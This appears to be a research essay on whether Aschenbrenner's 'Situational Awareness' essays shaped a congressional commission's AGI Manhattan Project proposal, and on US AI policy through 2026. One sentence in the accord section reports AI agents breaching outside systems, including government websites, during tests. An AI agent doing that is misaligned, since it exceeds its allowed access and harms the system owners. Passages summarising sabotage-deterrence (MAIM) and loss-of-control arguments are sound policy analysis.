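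| OpenAI's leaders | Kuiken | Altman was due at the first forum | Plausible, but the idea need not have come from Aschenbrenner |
| The essays | Ivanka Trump | She praised them in public | Documented |
| Ivanka Trump | Any commissioner | Nothing specific | Unsupported |
| Aschenbrenner's Stanford talk | Kuiken | Kuiken has a fellowship at Stanford | Unsupported |

No route from Aschenbrenner to the commission is fully documented. The shortest possible route is that Kuiken or Helberg read the essays, which were available online and could be read in a weekend. The longer routes through mutual acquaintances each require more things to have happened.

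*Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Schumer's Senate office, lists Collison among the speakers, along with Bajraktari and the investor Marc Andreessen. Collison knew Aschenbrenner and probably met Kuiken. But the forum took place in autumn 2023, more than six months before the essays came out, and its subject was innovation. To pass on Aschenbrenner's ideas, Collison would have had to learn of them early and mention them to a Senate aide, or stay in touch with Kuiken and recommend the essays later.

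On 30 September 2024, Aschenbrenner discussed the essays at Stanford with the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, as announced in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Situational Awareness* (2024). Kuiken already had a visiting fellowship at the university, and the commission's last editing session was ten days later. But Stanford has thousands of researchers, and there is no evidence that Kuiken attended the event or knew about it.

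It is easy to find more connections like these that are accurate but aren't evidence of anything. Shulman used to work for Thiel, a co-founder of Palantir, and Helberg advised Palantir's chief executive. Kuiken sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, an AI company where Aschenbrenner's fiancée is chief of staff to the chief executive and his former roommate is a researcher. Kuiken's biography doesn't include the date he joined the council, and he was still looking for private-sector work in May 2024.

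A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why such chains are easy to find. Suppose a researcher checks each of the twelve commissioners against thirty people who know Aschenbrenner, which makes 360 pairs. If each pair has a 1% chance of being connected by coincidence, and the pairs are independent, the chance of finding at least one connection is about 97%. The researcher would almost certainly find one even if the essays had no influence, so a connection is very weak evidence of influence. The real chance per pair is probably well above 1%, because people in AI and national security attend the same conferences and sit on the same boards.

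Evidence of what people sent or told each other would be much more useful than evidence that they knew each other. An email in which Kuiken sent the essays to the commission's staff would nearly settle whether they influenced the recommendation. A calendar entry for a briefing by Aschenbrenner would be nearly as good, as would a statement from whoever wrote the first draft about what they were reading at the time. Evidence against influence could be just as specific, such as a memo in Schumer's files showing that Kuiken had suggested a national AGI programme to him in 2023 or early 2024. The Freedom of Information Act does not cover Congress, so Schumer or Kuiken would have to choose to release such a memo.

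The easiest step would be for an interviewer to ask Kuiken whether he had read the essays before he proposed the idea. If he said yes, the answer would be easier to believe because he would be giving up some of the credit for having the idea early. If he said no, it would still be worth asking whether Helberg or Sims had read them.

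## Citations: how security writers used and disputed the idea

Aschenbrenner could have changed how people in American national security think about AI even if his essays never reached the commission. If he did, security writers should have begun to mention him, and published mentions are easier to check than Goldman's claim that officials passed the essays around in private. A citation shows that a writer knew of a work and thought it worth mentioning. It is weaker evidence of where the writer got the idea, because people often cite the best-known or most official version of something they already believed.

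### Which source security writers name

Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, has published replies to both Aschenbrenner and the commission. Kannegieter (2024) disputed Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by 2027 in *AI Timelines and National Security*. Chessen and Martell (2025) responded to the commission in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*. Chessen is a former diplomat with a fellowship at the research organisation RAND, and Martell was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer. The day after the commission released its recommendation, Tegmark (2024) condemned it in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*. He is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI.

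Other writers asked how a national project would turn out. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect rivals to sabotage it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls such a project very dangerous and unlikely to achieve its goals. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests ways to make it safer. Zweibelson's Marine Corps University Press article, *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026), considers how AGI would affect war.

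The table also lists Gladstone AI's *America's Superintelligence Project*, a January 2025 memo on AGI from the Special Competitive Studies Project's *Memos to the President*, and a congressional hearing covered in Defense One's *How the rapid pace of AI connects to China's threats toward Taiwan*.

| Text | Date | Source named |
|---|---|---|
| Kannegieter | August 2024 | The essays (the recommendation did not exist yet) |
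| Tegmark | November 2024 | The commission |
| Special Competitive Studies Project | January 2025 | Neither |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | March 2025 | The commission in the main text, the essays in an appendix |
| Chessen and Martell | April 2025 | The commission |
| *America's Superintelligence Project* | April 2025 | Both |
| *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* | May 2025 | Both |
| House Oversight Committee hearing | September 2025 | Neither, going by Defense One's account |
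| Hastings-Woodhouse | September 2025 | The commission, in her introduction |
| Zweibelson | February 2026 | The essays |

These ten texts are not a random sample. All of them treat AGI as a matter of national security, and most are the kind that turn up in a search for Aschenbrenner, the commission or an AI Manhattan Project. Such a search favours texts that cite one of them, so the table can't show what share of security writing mentions them. The table also has only one text with a link to RAND and one from a military press.

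Of the nine texts published after the recommendation, six name the commission and four name the essays. The difference is too small to mean much, and it arises because someone arguing about policy is more likely to respond to a formal proposal to Congress than to a young investor's forecast. If the commission got the idea from Aschenbrenner, the writers who cite only the commission were passing on his influence without knowing it.

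Zweibelson provides the clearest sign of the essays' reach. He borrows Aschenbrenner's comparison of the step from AI to AGI with the step from atomic to hydrogen bombs. He also credits "Aschenbrenner and others" with calling for a government-run "Manhattan AI Project", which presents a prediction as a proposal. He criticises Aschenbrenner for not considering that a country might use nuclear weapons to stop a rival from reaching AGI first, and for drawing heavily on the philosopher Nick Bostrom without citing him. If that last criticism is right, Aschenbrenner himself did not name an important source. But Zweibelson wrote 15 months after the recommendation, and one author's reading is weak evidence about the armed forces.

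### The White House memorandum and the House hearing

President Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* on 24 October 2024, almost four weeks before the commission released its report, so the memorandum can't have cited the recommendation. Presidents' directives mostly cite laws and earlier orders, so citations are a poor test of what influenced them. It is more useful to ask when officials started work.

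Work on the Biden administration's National Security Memorandum on AI began before the *Situational Awareness* essays were published. Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required the memorandum, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. In the White House's *Background Press Call* (2024), an official said the administration had been working on it for "the last year or so", with instructions to keep America's edge over its rivals.

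Parts of the memorandum still resemble Aschenbrenner's essays. Barnes & Thornburg's *White House Releases Memorandum on Advancing US Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* quotes a passage on protecting AI research from foreign intelligence services "to maintain a lead in foundational capabilities". FedScoop reported that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, warned of "squandering our hard-earned lead" if the government did not adopt AI faster. The White House was closer to Aschenbrenner than the commission was on theft, which the recommendation leaves out. Officials may have strengthened the passage on theft after reading the essays, but they already had orders to preserve the lead, and protecting research is an obvious part of that.

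Samuel Hammond, who in 2023 had called for a Manhattan Project for AI safety, testified at the House Oversight Committee's hearing in September 2025. He said AI would probably match human intelligence by 2029, a date he credited to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose prediction had circulated in Silicon Valley for more than two decades. Defense One wrote that nobody in Washington would have taken such a date seriously ten years earlier. A forecast close to Aschenbrenner's had thus become respectable in Congress, but it was credited to Kurzweil. Hammond used it to argue for more chip factories and tighter limits on chip sales to China, neither of which requires a national AGI project.

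### A memo that echoes the commission

The Special Competitive Studies Project, the think tank Eric Schmidt set up, issued its AGI memo about two months after the commission's report. The commission had asked Congress to "establish and fund" a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The memo urges the government to "establish and fund" a set of programmes "dedicated to acquiring AGI platforms and applications". "Establish and fund" is ordinary legislative language, but its use alongside the second phrase suggests that the memo's writers worked from the recommendation, or that the same people helped with both. Kuiken now advises the think tank.

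The memo has 26 footnotes and cites neither the commission nor Aschenbrenner. It does cite a blog post by Sam Altman, the 2021 report of the AI commission that Schmidt chaired, and an article about AGI and the presidency by the think tank's own president, Ylli Bajraktari. If the memo's wording does come from the recommendation, the think tank used a source without naming it. *Foreign Policy* published Bajraktari's article on 30 September 2024, ten days before the commission's last editing session, so a commissioner could also have met the idea there that the next president would have to deal with AGI.

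The memo's proposals are less like The Project. The memo calls for several "moonshot" programmes at once and describes them as affordable, whereas Aschenbrenner expects a single effort costing trillions. One programme would be a computing cluster on a military base near Washington, run by a general. A six-month steering committee would follow the model of the National Defense Research Committee of 1940, whose scientists helped start work on radar and the atomic bomb.

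The memo also gives some evidence that China is trying to build AGI. Garrison Lovely had looked for such evidence in the commission's report and found none. The memo names two Beijing research institutes that openly pursue AGI, but this is far from showing that China has a crash programme.

### An old idea that became famous

In Gladstone AI's *America's Superintelligence Project*, Jeremie and Edouard Harris present the recommendation as the most formal of a growing number of calls for government involvement. They also credit *Situational Awareness* with bringing an idea long familiar in Silicon Valley into the mainstream.

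The idea's long history in Silicon Valley supports a common source. The company's team says conversations with friends at OpenAI in 2020 convinced it that AI would become a security problem. It investigated the leading laboratories from 2022 to early 2024 and heard from insiders that foreign states were regularly stealing models. Kuiken had at least as good a chance to hear such things while he worked for Schumer.

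The idea became better known after June 2024, which suggests that the essays amplified it. It may have been new to Washington even if it was old in San Francisco, and the commissioners may have found an AGI programme easier to accept because Aschenbrenner had got people talking about it. But to show that he was widely read, the report links to a post by Ivanka Trump, who held no office. The company also asked dozens of congressional offices which proposals they would consider, and wrote about how far opinion there still had to move. This was ten months after the essays and five months after the recommendation, so Congress had evidently not been persuaded.

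Written sources from before June 2024 also support the common-source explanation. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), subtitled "How Could We Tell When AGI is a 'Manhattan Project' Away?", is about feasibility and does not call for the government to start such a project. But it linked AGI to the Manhattan Project almost four years before Aschenbrenner did, so the same link in the recommendation is weaker evidence of borrowing from him.

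The Senate had also taken up AGI before the essays appeared. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes a May 2024 passage in which Schumer and three other senators encouraged committees to define AGI, assess how likely and how dangerous it was, and develop a policy based on that assessment. Kuiken, who left Schumer's staff that month, would have had good reason to be thinking about AGI policy when he joined the commission, though he went on to propose a race rather than the assessment the senators had asked for.

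### Would a crash programme invite sabotage?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published their strategy in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. Schmidt's involvement is surprising because his own think tank had called for "Manhattan-like" programmes only two months earlier.

Like Aschenbrenner, Hendrycks and colleagues expect superintelligence to come from automated research. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI running at once, each working a hundred times as fast as a human researcher. Even if the copies sped up progress only tenfold, a country would make ten years of advances in one year. It might then find a weapon that neutralized its rivals' nuclear deterrents and left them at its mercy.

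They disagree with him from this point on. They argue that China would see an American project of this kind as a threat whatever happened. If the Americans lost control of their AI, China might be destroyed along with everyone else, and if they kept control, China would have to obey them. The Chinese government would therefore want to stop the project before it finished, regardless of which outcome was more likely.

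China would also have the means to sabotage an American project. Spies could break into the developers' phones and messages to learn what to attack. Hackers or insiders could then quietly corrupt the training data or the model, and the Americans might blame the poor results on bad luck, since training runs are hard to predict. If that failed, China could launch open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Building the data centre underground would not help much, because construction would take three to five times as long and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and insiders could still sabotage it.

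A government that understood this would not start a project it expected to lose. Hendrycks and colleagues call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" that discouraged nuclear war. They think it already exists but has to be maintained. They recommend that each side make clear which actions would provoke which response, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that rivals don't attack ordinary commercial services by mistake. They see the stand-off as temporary and hope that countries will eventually develop superintelligence slowly and under joint supervision.

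The comparison with nuclear deterrence has a weak point. A nuclear war would destroy a country, while sabotage might cost it only the project. Suppose that success is worth G to a government, that sabotage would cost it C, and that rivals have a probability s of stopping the project. A government that cared about nothing else would go ahead if:

(1 − s) × G > s × C, which is the same as s < G / (G + C)

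If success were worth ten times what a government would lose from sabotage, rivals would need about a 91% chance of stopping the project to deter it. A government is therefore harder to deter the more decisive it believes superintelligence to be. Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that sabotage is easy enough to give rivals that chance, or that rivals can increase the government's losses by threatening other targets.

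*Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence promising but finds other problems. Sabotage would probably delay AI without stopping it permanently, and an attack could lead to a wider war. If developers learned to protect their projects from hackers and insiders, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, which would be much more dangerous. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), written two months before the MAIM paper, also warned of a pre-emptive attack, but added that rivals might prefer to steal the research. The original Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union despite its secrecy, so an American crash programme could speed up China's.

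A supporter of a national project could reply that private laboratories are vulnerable to the same attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves describe the largest corporate efforts as "AI Manhattan Projects" already under way. A government programme would presumably alarm Beijing more than a company's, but the government could protect it better, which is Aschenbrenner's main reason for wanting one. Gladstone AI accepts that China would try sabotage and concludes that the project should include its own operations to disrupt Chinese ones. Hendrycks and colleagues would see that as escalation.

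The plan they attack also differs somewhat from the commission's. They describe a desert compound where top researchers pursue a monopoly of power through superintelligence. The commission's recommendation mentions no compound and would work through contracts with companies. Aschenbrenner, however, does expect the core researchers to move to a secure location. They cite his essays only in an appendix, as an aggressive call to seize a strategic monopoly, but they seem to have read the recommendation with something like The Project in mind. In a news article, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'*, Nolan (2025) simplified this further by setting the paper against the congressional commission's proposal without mentioning Aschenbrenner.

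### A moon landing or a power supply instead of a bomb

Chessen and Martell agree that the US should lead in AGI and that a large national programme could help, but they object to using the Manhattan Project as the model. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each took about 0.4 per cent of national output a year, which Chessen and Martell put at $100 billion today. But the Manhattan Project was a secret military effort to make one weapon, while Apollo was public and civilian and produced technology with many uses.

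Chessen and Martell worry mainly that the public would distrust AI developed in secret by the military, as it came to distrust nuclear power. They count 11 deaths from nuclear power in the US in 70 years, yet Americans turned against it, partly because they associated it with nuclear weapons. Chessen and Martell also doubt that the US would outbuild China, which planned 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035 and was adding generating capacity five times as fast. They would rather the US became the country that uses AI best. Their programme would fund AI education, help for small businesses, safety research, new power plants, and research into methods that companies neglect.

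Chessen and Martell's plan suits a technology whose benefits arrive gradually as people learn to use it. If Aschenbrenner is right that AGI would soon lead to superintelligence, the first few months would matter more than how many small businesses had adopted it, and an open programme would give China the results. Chessen and Martell want to protect expensive models from theft, but they think that trying to keep knowledge of AGI secret will probably fail. They also hope that a peaceful image would keep the rivalry with China from becoming military. But Apollo was itself part of a race with the Soviet Union, and Beijing would care more about what an American AGI could do than about what Washington called the programme.

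A month after the essays appeared, an online critic questioned whether AGI is like a bomb. The critic accepted that AGI was near and would be vital to armed forces, but pointed out that the same was once true of electricity, and no government had started a Manhattan Project to control it. Every tank and missile depends on steel, computing and electric power, yet governments buy these from private industry and keep only the final steps of making weapons secret. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the state oversees nearly the whole production chain.

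The critic found support in the essays, where Aschenbrenner describes current models as "hobbled" until someone adds tools and context. In his example, GPT-4 alone solved about 2 per cent of a set of real programming problems, but 14 to 23 per cent as part of an AI agent called Devin. If models need this much extra work, an army could buy them like electricity and keep its own tools and data secret.

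One reader replied that electricity has no step a government can easily deny to a rival, whereas AI has several. Training a leading model takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, much as a bomb takes enriched uranium, and a thief who copies the finished model avoids the expense of training it. Another reader doubted that governments would act in time, because too many companies might have the chips and the knowledge by then.

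The disagreement is about how much work remains once a model exists. If military users must spend years adapting it, AGI will be closer to electricity, the comparison people preferred at the commission's own hearing in February 2024. But if the model can do that work itself, stealing it would be more like stealing a weapon.

### Tegmark and the problem of control

Tegmark's objection would apply even if China did nothing. He argues that a system better than people at all thinking would also be better at AI research, so it could improve and copy itself very quickly. Nobody knows how to predict or control such a system, or how to make its goals match ours, and countries in a race would have no time to find out. Tegmark calls an AGI race a "suicide race" because the winner would probably lose control of the system soon after winning. He wants the US to build "Tool AI" instead, systems that strengthen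 industry, science and defence without replacing human judgement in general.

He overstates parts of his case. He accuses the commission of "scientific fraud" for suggesting that AGI is almost certainly controllable, but the recommendation does not discuss control. It would be fairer to say the commission ignored the question. He also claims a scientific consensus, but Hastings-Woodhouse finds little consensus on how hard control will be and quotes Anthropic's view that it could be anywhere from "very easy to impossible".

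Even so, he has some support among people who share the commission's concern with national power. Hendrycks and colleagues think loss of control is "highly likely and the default" if anyone automates AI research at full speed. They recall that the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. They fear that officials in an AI race might accept a risk above 10 per cent.

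Aschenbrenner answers that the race will happen anyway, and that a country with a clear lead can slow down and solve the safety problems. This depends on the lead being real and on leaders being willing to give it up. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes rules intended to make slowing down more likely. She would give a board of technical experts the legal power to refuse new training runs, set in advance the danger levels at which work must stop, and let junior staff raise the alarm. She takes no position on whether there should be a government project, but one with these rules, none of which the commission asked for, might be safer than competing companies without them.

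### Kannegieter and the forecast for 2027

Kannegieter did not rule out AGI, but he thought Aschenbrenner's date for it rested on several leaps of faith, and that believing AGI was imminent could lead officials to justify almost anything. His strongest claim was that language models match patterns and cannot reason. In July 2024 the best AI score on ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles, was 43 per cent, compared with a human average of 84. GPT-4 also did badly at arithmetic with long numbers. Kannegieter added that developers could run out of good training data by about 2028, and that Aschenbrenner mentioned hallucination, or models making things up, only once in 165 pages.

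Later test results have weakened Kannegieter's argument about reasoning. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that OpenAI's o3 model scored 25 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, on which its predecessor had scored 2 per cent a few months earlier. In December 2024 a preview version of o3 also scored 87.5 per cent on the ARC puzzles, which Kannegieter had used to argue that such systems could not reason. That score was above the human average he cited, though the model may still reason differently from people.

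Kannegieter's doubts about reliability have held up better. He warned that an AI researcher that builds on its own mistakes would soon be useless, which bears directly on the test for AGI in *Situational Awareness*. AI has taken over part of a researcher's work. *America's Superintelligence Project* cites laboratory insiders who said that AI had written as much as half of their laboratory's code by February 2025. A year later, Zweibelson, who expects AGI within a decade, still thought that AI could speed up a doctoral student's work but not produce a competitive dissertation by itself. Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed, and in late 2026 his forecast looks much less rash than it did when Kannegieter wrote.

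This progress also makes the essays' influence harder to measure. A security official who takes AGI seriously in 2026 may have read Aschenbrenner in 2024, or may equally have watched the models improve. The more accurate his forecast proves, the more easily officials could have reached the same view without reading him.

### What a rebuttal can show

Kannegieter, Tegmark and Hendrycks all criticized the idea of an AGI race. Because critics answer ideas they think other people might believe, this is good evidence that the race had become a serious position in the debate, but poor evidence that officials had adopted it. Critics have most reason to write before a decision, while they can still prevent it, and they may exaggerate an opponent's influence to make their reply seem urgent.

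*Superintelligence Strategy*, co-written by a former chief executive of Google, rejects the Manhattan Project proposal and two others that it says had gained prominence: lifting all restrictions on AI, and a voluntary halt by every major power. The US government had adopted no such halt in March 2025, so a proposal's rebuttal in the paper does not show that any official supported it.

Kannegieter's rebuttal came out on 2 August 2024, the last day of the commission's second planned editing session, with two more sessions to come. By then, readers of a national security publication could learn the essays' main claims from a critic's summary. This makes indirect influence on the commission a little more plausible, though a commissioner who learned of the essays from Kannegieter would also have heard the case against them.

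Evidence that the idea was adopted, and not only debated, would include a budget request, a contract or an order from someone with the authority to carry it out.

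## Action: what the US government did after the recommendation

Two years after the commission made its recommendation, the United States had no Manhattan Project for AGI. Officials had borrowed the name several times, and by late 2026 the White House was far more involved in AI companies' affairs than it had been in 2024. But most government actions had different aims from Aschenbrenner's or the commission's, and some worked against theirs.

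### The recommendation in Congress

In February 2025 the commissioners were still presenting their report to lawmakers and administration officials, according to Axios. Both parties wanted to outcompete China, so the audience was receptive to the AGI programme. But Congress was mostly busy with reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority.

Congress passed a small measure on AGI that year. The defence act for fiscal 2026, which also included the BIOSECURE Act, required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 2026. The committee is to study where AI is heading, including towards AGI, and how the armed forces should adopt and govern it. This is closer to the assessment that Schumer and three other senators requested in May 2024 than to a race to AGI. Aschenbrenner might compare the steering committee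 to the uranium committee of 1939, which also gave Fermi $6,000 for research.

Funding or a DX rating would be a better sign that Congress or the Pentagon had acted on the recommendation. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, the commentator Dubach (2026) checked the essays' predictions against events up to May 2026. He found that Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars and that the government had not used the Defense Production Act, the law behind DX ratings, for a project of this kind. Dubach might not have noticed a Pentagon rating for a narrower item, but a crash programme would be hard to miss in the federal budget.

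By the end of 2026 Congress was giving advanced AI much more attention, but mainly with the aim of regulating it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills on frontier AI (the most capable models). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would set up a programme to build AGI. The strictest, the SAFE AI Act, would let officials limit how fast a company's systems gain new capabilities, whereas the commission had asked Congress to help companies go faster.

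The SAFE AI Act is some evidence for Aschenbrenner's complaint that regulation is too slow. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the act's biggest problem. The act was also still a discussion draft.

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Its first set of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". The report found that American businesses already widely used the models because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best, and that the US had no open-weight rival at the same price and performance. In the foreword, the chairmen compared the problem to Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese companies whose equipment small American phone carriers kept buying after a House committee warned against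 it in 2012. They feared that the country would come to depend on a Chinese product, which is different from fearing that it would lose a race to a decisive weapon.

### The commission changes the subject

USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) does not publicly repeat the commission's proposal for an AGI programme. Recommendation eight is classified, and the list gives only its subject, advanced technology competition between the US and China. The commission could have renewed the proposal there, perhaps with details it did not want China to read, but secrecy would be a strange choice for an idea it had announced to the press a year earlier.

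The most ambitious technology proposal on the public list was a national "Quantum First" goal for quantum computing by 2030. The commission wanted significant funding, a new institute for quantum software, and a focus on codebreaking, drug discovery and new materials. This was more specific than the AGI recommendation, which had no deadline. *Breaking Defense* also put quantum technology first in its report on the commission's advice, *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025).

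The commission gave nearly the same reasons that Kuiken had given for the AGI programme. It presumed that China was racing to build a quantum computer that could break codes and was probably hiding its best work, and it warned that the first country to succeed might gain an irreversible advantage. If Kuiken's reasoning worked equally well for quantum computers, it did not depend on Aschenbrenner's argument about automated research. A commissioner who expected superintelligence by 2030 would probably not have let AGI drop from the public list after one year.

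The commissioners do repeat recommendations on subjects that matter to them. In the same list, they cited their 2017 and 2023 recommendations on screening foreign investment and then made another. This makes it less likely, though still possible, that they simply saw no point in asking twice.

The commission kept parts of its AGI recommendation but dropped the goal. It again asked for multiyear purchasing commitments, this time for products made with biotechnology, and for wider use of the government's industrial mobilisation powers. It also addressed Chinese companies' use of rented chips in other countries, a gap that its 2024 chapter had identified without making a recommendation. It proposed that Chinese customers be allowed to rent the most powerful exportable chips through the cloud but not to buy them, with checks on who was renting and why.

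The commission's next report came out on 18 November 2026. USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has one chapter on how China is turning data into an economic and military asset and another on the technologies behind AI, from chips to model weights. Radio Free Asia's Chinese-language summary, *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), describes some of the report's 30 recommendations. The commission wanted independent security checks on Chinese open-weight models before Americans used them for sensitive purposes. It also wanted companies that export advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sales would not use up manufacturing capacity the US needed. The summary does not mention an AGI programme, but it leaves out many of the recommendations.

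Kuiken, by then the commission's vice chair, had also shifted his focus. *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), a Chinese news article from 观察者网, reports that he told Reuters in an August interview that a national data strategy was the commission's most important recommendation. He had described the AGI programme in almost the same way. People in his role may describe several recommendations like this, so his earlier phrase is weaker evidence of a deep commitment to AGI than it first seemed.

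### The Energy Department's Manhattan Projects

The executive branch embraced the Manhattan Project comparison much more than Congress did. In April 2025 the Energy Department named 16 federal locations, including Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, as possible sites for data centres, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the global race for AI dominance "the next Manhattan project". But the department was offering land to private developers, who would build and run the data centres.

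Wright hardly needed Aschenbrenner or the commission to suggest the phrase. His department is a descendant of the Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the Manhattan Project from General Groves, and it still owns the laboratories that made the bomb. An energy secretary praising a big project at Oak Ridge would very likely mention the Manhattan Project anyway. Wright may still have noticed the commission's report, since the commissioners were promoting it to the administration that winter.

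In July 2025, the White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, which likens the contest with China to the space race rather than the Manhattan Project. Most of its more than 90 proposed actions would help companies build and sell AI, for example through faster permits for data centres and power plants, fewer regulations, and exports of American AI to allies. The plan does not propose a national project to build AGI.

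The plan partly overlaps with the essays and the recommendation. It calls for highly secure data centres for military and intelligence work, and for help protecting AI companies from spies and hackers. It would also have the Pentagon sign agreements with cloud companies for priority access to computing power in a national emergency. Like a DX rating, these agreements would put the government ahead of other customers, but only in a crisis and for military use, not to build AGI.

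The plan encourages American companies to release open-weight models so that the rest of the world will build on them, whereas Aschenbrenner wants the government to guard the weights of the most advanced models like military secrets. Dean Ball, who helped write the plan, had read the essays but was inclined to reject their nuclear comparison and did not adopt their conclusion.

President Trump's order of 24 November 2025, which launched the Genesis Mission, came closest to the commission's language. It described the mission as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order required the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, train AI models on the data, and use AI agents to test hypotheses and automate parts of research. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific problems, in fields such as nuclear fusion,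 biotechnology and new materials, and 270 days to show that the platform could work on at least one of them.

Automated research is also central to *Situational Awareness*, but that research is on AI itself, whereas the Genesis Mission applies AI to physics, chemistry and biology. The Mission's main stated goal is to double the productivity of American science within a decade. That would be a great achievement, but a modest one compared with the century of progress in a few years that *Situational Awareness* describes.

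The order organises the 17 national laboratories, which the Energy Department already oversaw, but gives the government no authority over OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. These companies were among 24 organisations that signed collaboration agreements with the department in December 2025, and they continued to compete with one another.

The order made its work dependent on funding from Congress. An early round of funding, announced that December, totalled about $320 million. Kuiken had suggested at least $10 billion for the AGI programme, about thirty times as much. Dubach concludes that the Genesis Mission used the rhetoric Aschenbrenner had predicted without creating the institutions. Even the rhetoric is weak evidence for the essays, because the order bases its comparison to the Manhattan Project on the Energy Department's wartime origins.

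### Selling chips to the rival

In December 2025, a month after the order, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful chip for training and running AI models, to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent of the revenue going to the US government. A government racing a rival to build a decisive weapon would not normally allow such sales. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. Tencent was to get 150,000 of them and Alibaba 75,000. The Pentagon now classes both firms as Chinese military companies.

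By May, Nvidia and AMD had not yet delivered any of these chips, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. The sales may have done little for Chinese AI, but the approvals show what the administration was willing to allow. The administration had also scrapped a Biden-era rule limiting chip exports to much of the world, and in November 2025 it authorised 70,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips for companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Aschenbrenner had asked rhetorically in the essays whether anyone would do the Manhattan Project in the UAE.

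The policy began to change in late 2026 because of a spy scandal. *The New York Times* reported in October that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of a major Nvidia customer was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In mid-November the Commerce Department issued a rule to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill.

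Aschenbrenner had predicted something like this. He thought the discovery of Chinese spies inside AI laboratories was fairly likely to be a major factor in starting The Project, because every senator and security official would suddenly have "a strong opinion on the matter". In this case, the suspected target was a chipmaker. Members of Congress reacted strongly, calling for hearings, subpoenas and export controls, but they did not propose that the government take charge of AI development.

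Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), written in early December, describes a choice between trading with China deal by deal and firmly enforcing the controls on chips and computing power, and expects a policy between the two. The commission would prefer enforcement. Its 2026 report credited American export restrictions with causing most of China's shortage of computing power, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026).

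### The accord, the force and the dialogue

The White House became more directly involved with AI companies in September 2026. A researcher had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI could cause human extinction, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the industry to slow down. Companies also disclosed that their AI agents had breached outside systems, including government websites, during tests. Trump called the warnings about AI safety a "hoax" early in the month, but on 29 September he signed an accord on the safety of advanced models with the heads of leading AI companies (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

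The Associated Press reported that the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". By December the force had given developers until the end of the year to hire outside safety auditors.

A force for superintelligence under the country's top intelligence official resembles The Project, and Aschenbrenner correctly predicted that the national security state would get involved. But the force was checking on companies that continued to develop their own models, and its first known deadline concerned auditors, not chips or a secret laboratory. Its name is also weak evidence of the essays' influence, because "superintelligence" was a common word in the industry by then, and Meta had named a division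 after it in 2025.

The government may already have had more power than the accord suggests. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act, one of the new bills, would require companies to get official approval before releasing an advanced model, and that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing. If they are right, companies were seeking permission for releases though no law required it. Aschenbrenner describes similar "voluntary" cooperation, but he expects it to go much further and include a merger.

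Other proposals for government involvement had little to do with defence. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) gives sharing the wealth that AI creates as a possible reason for the government to own part of an AI company.

Trump was also talking to China. Axios reported in September that the two governments had agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for discussing AI incidents. On 18 November, the day the commission published its report, Trump arrived in Shenzhen and Xi Jinping met him at the airport, according to Radio Free Asia headlines. The visit would have been awkward if Trump had been about to start a crash programme against China, although rivals can negotiate while they race, as the US and the Soviet Union did over nuclear weapons.

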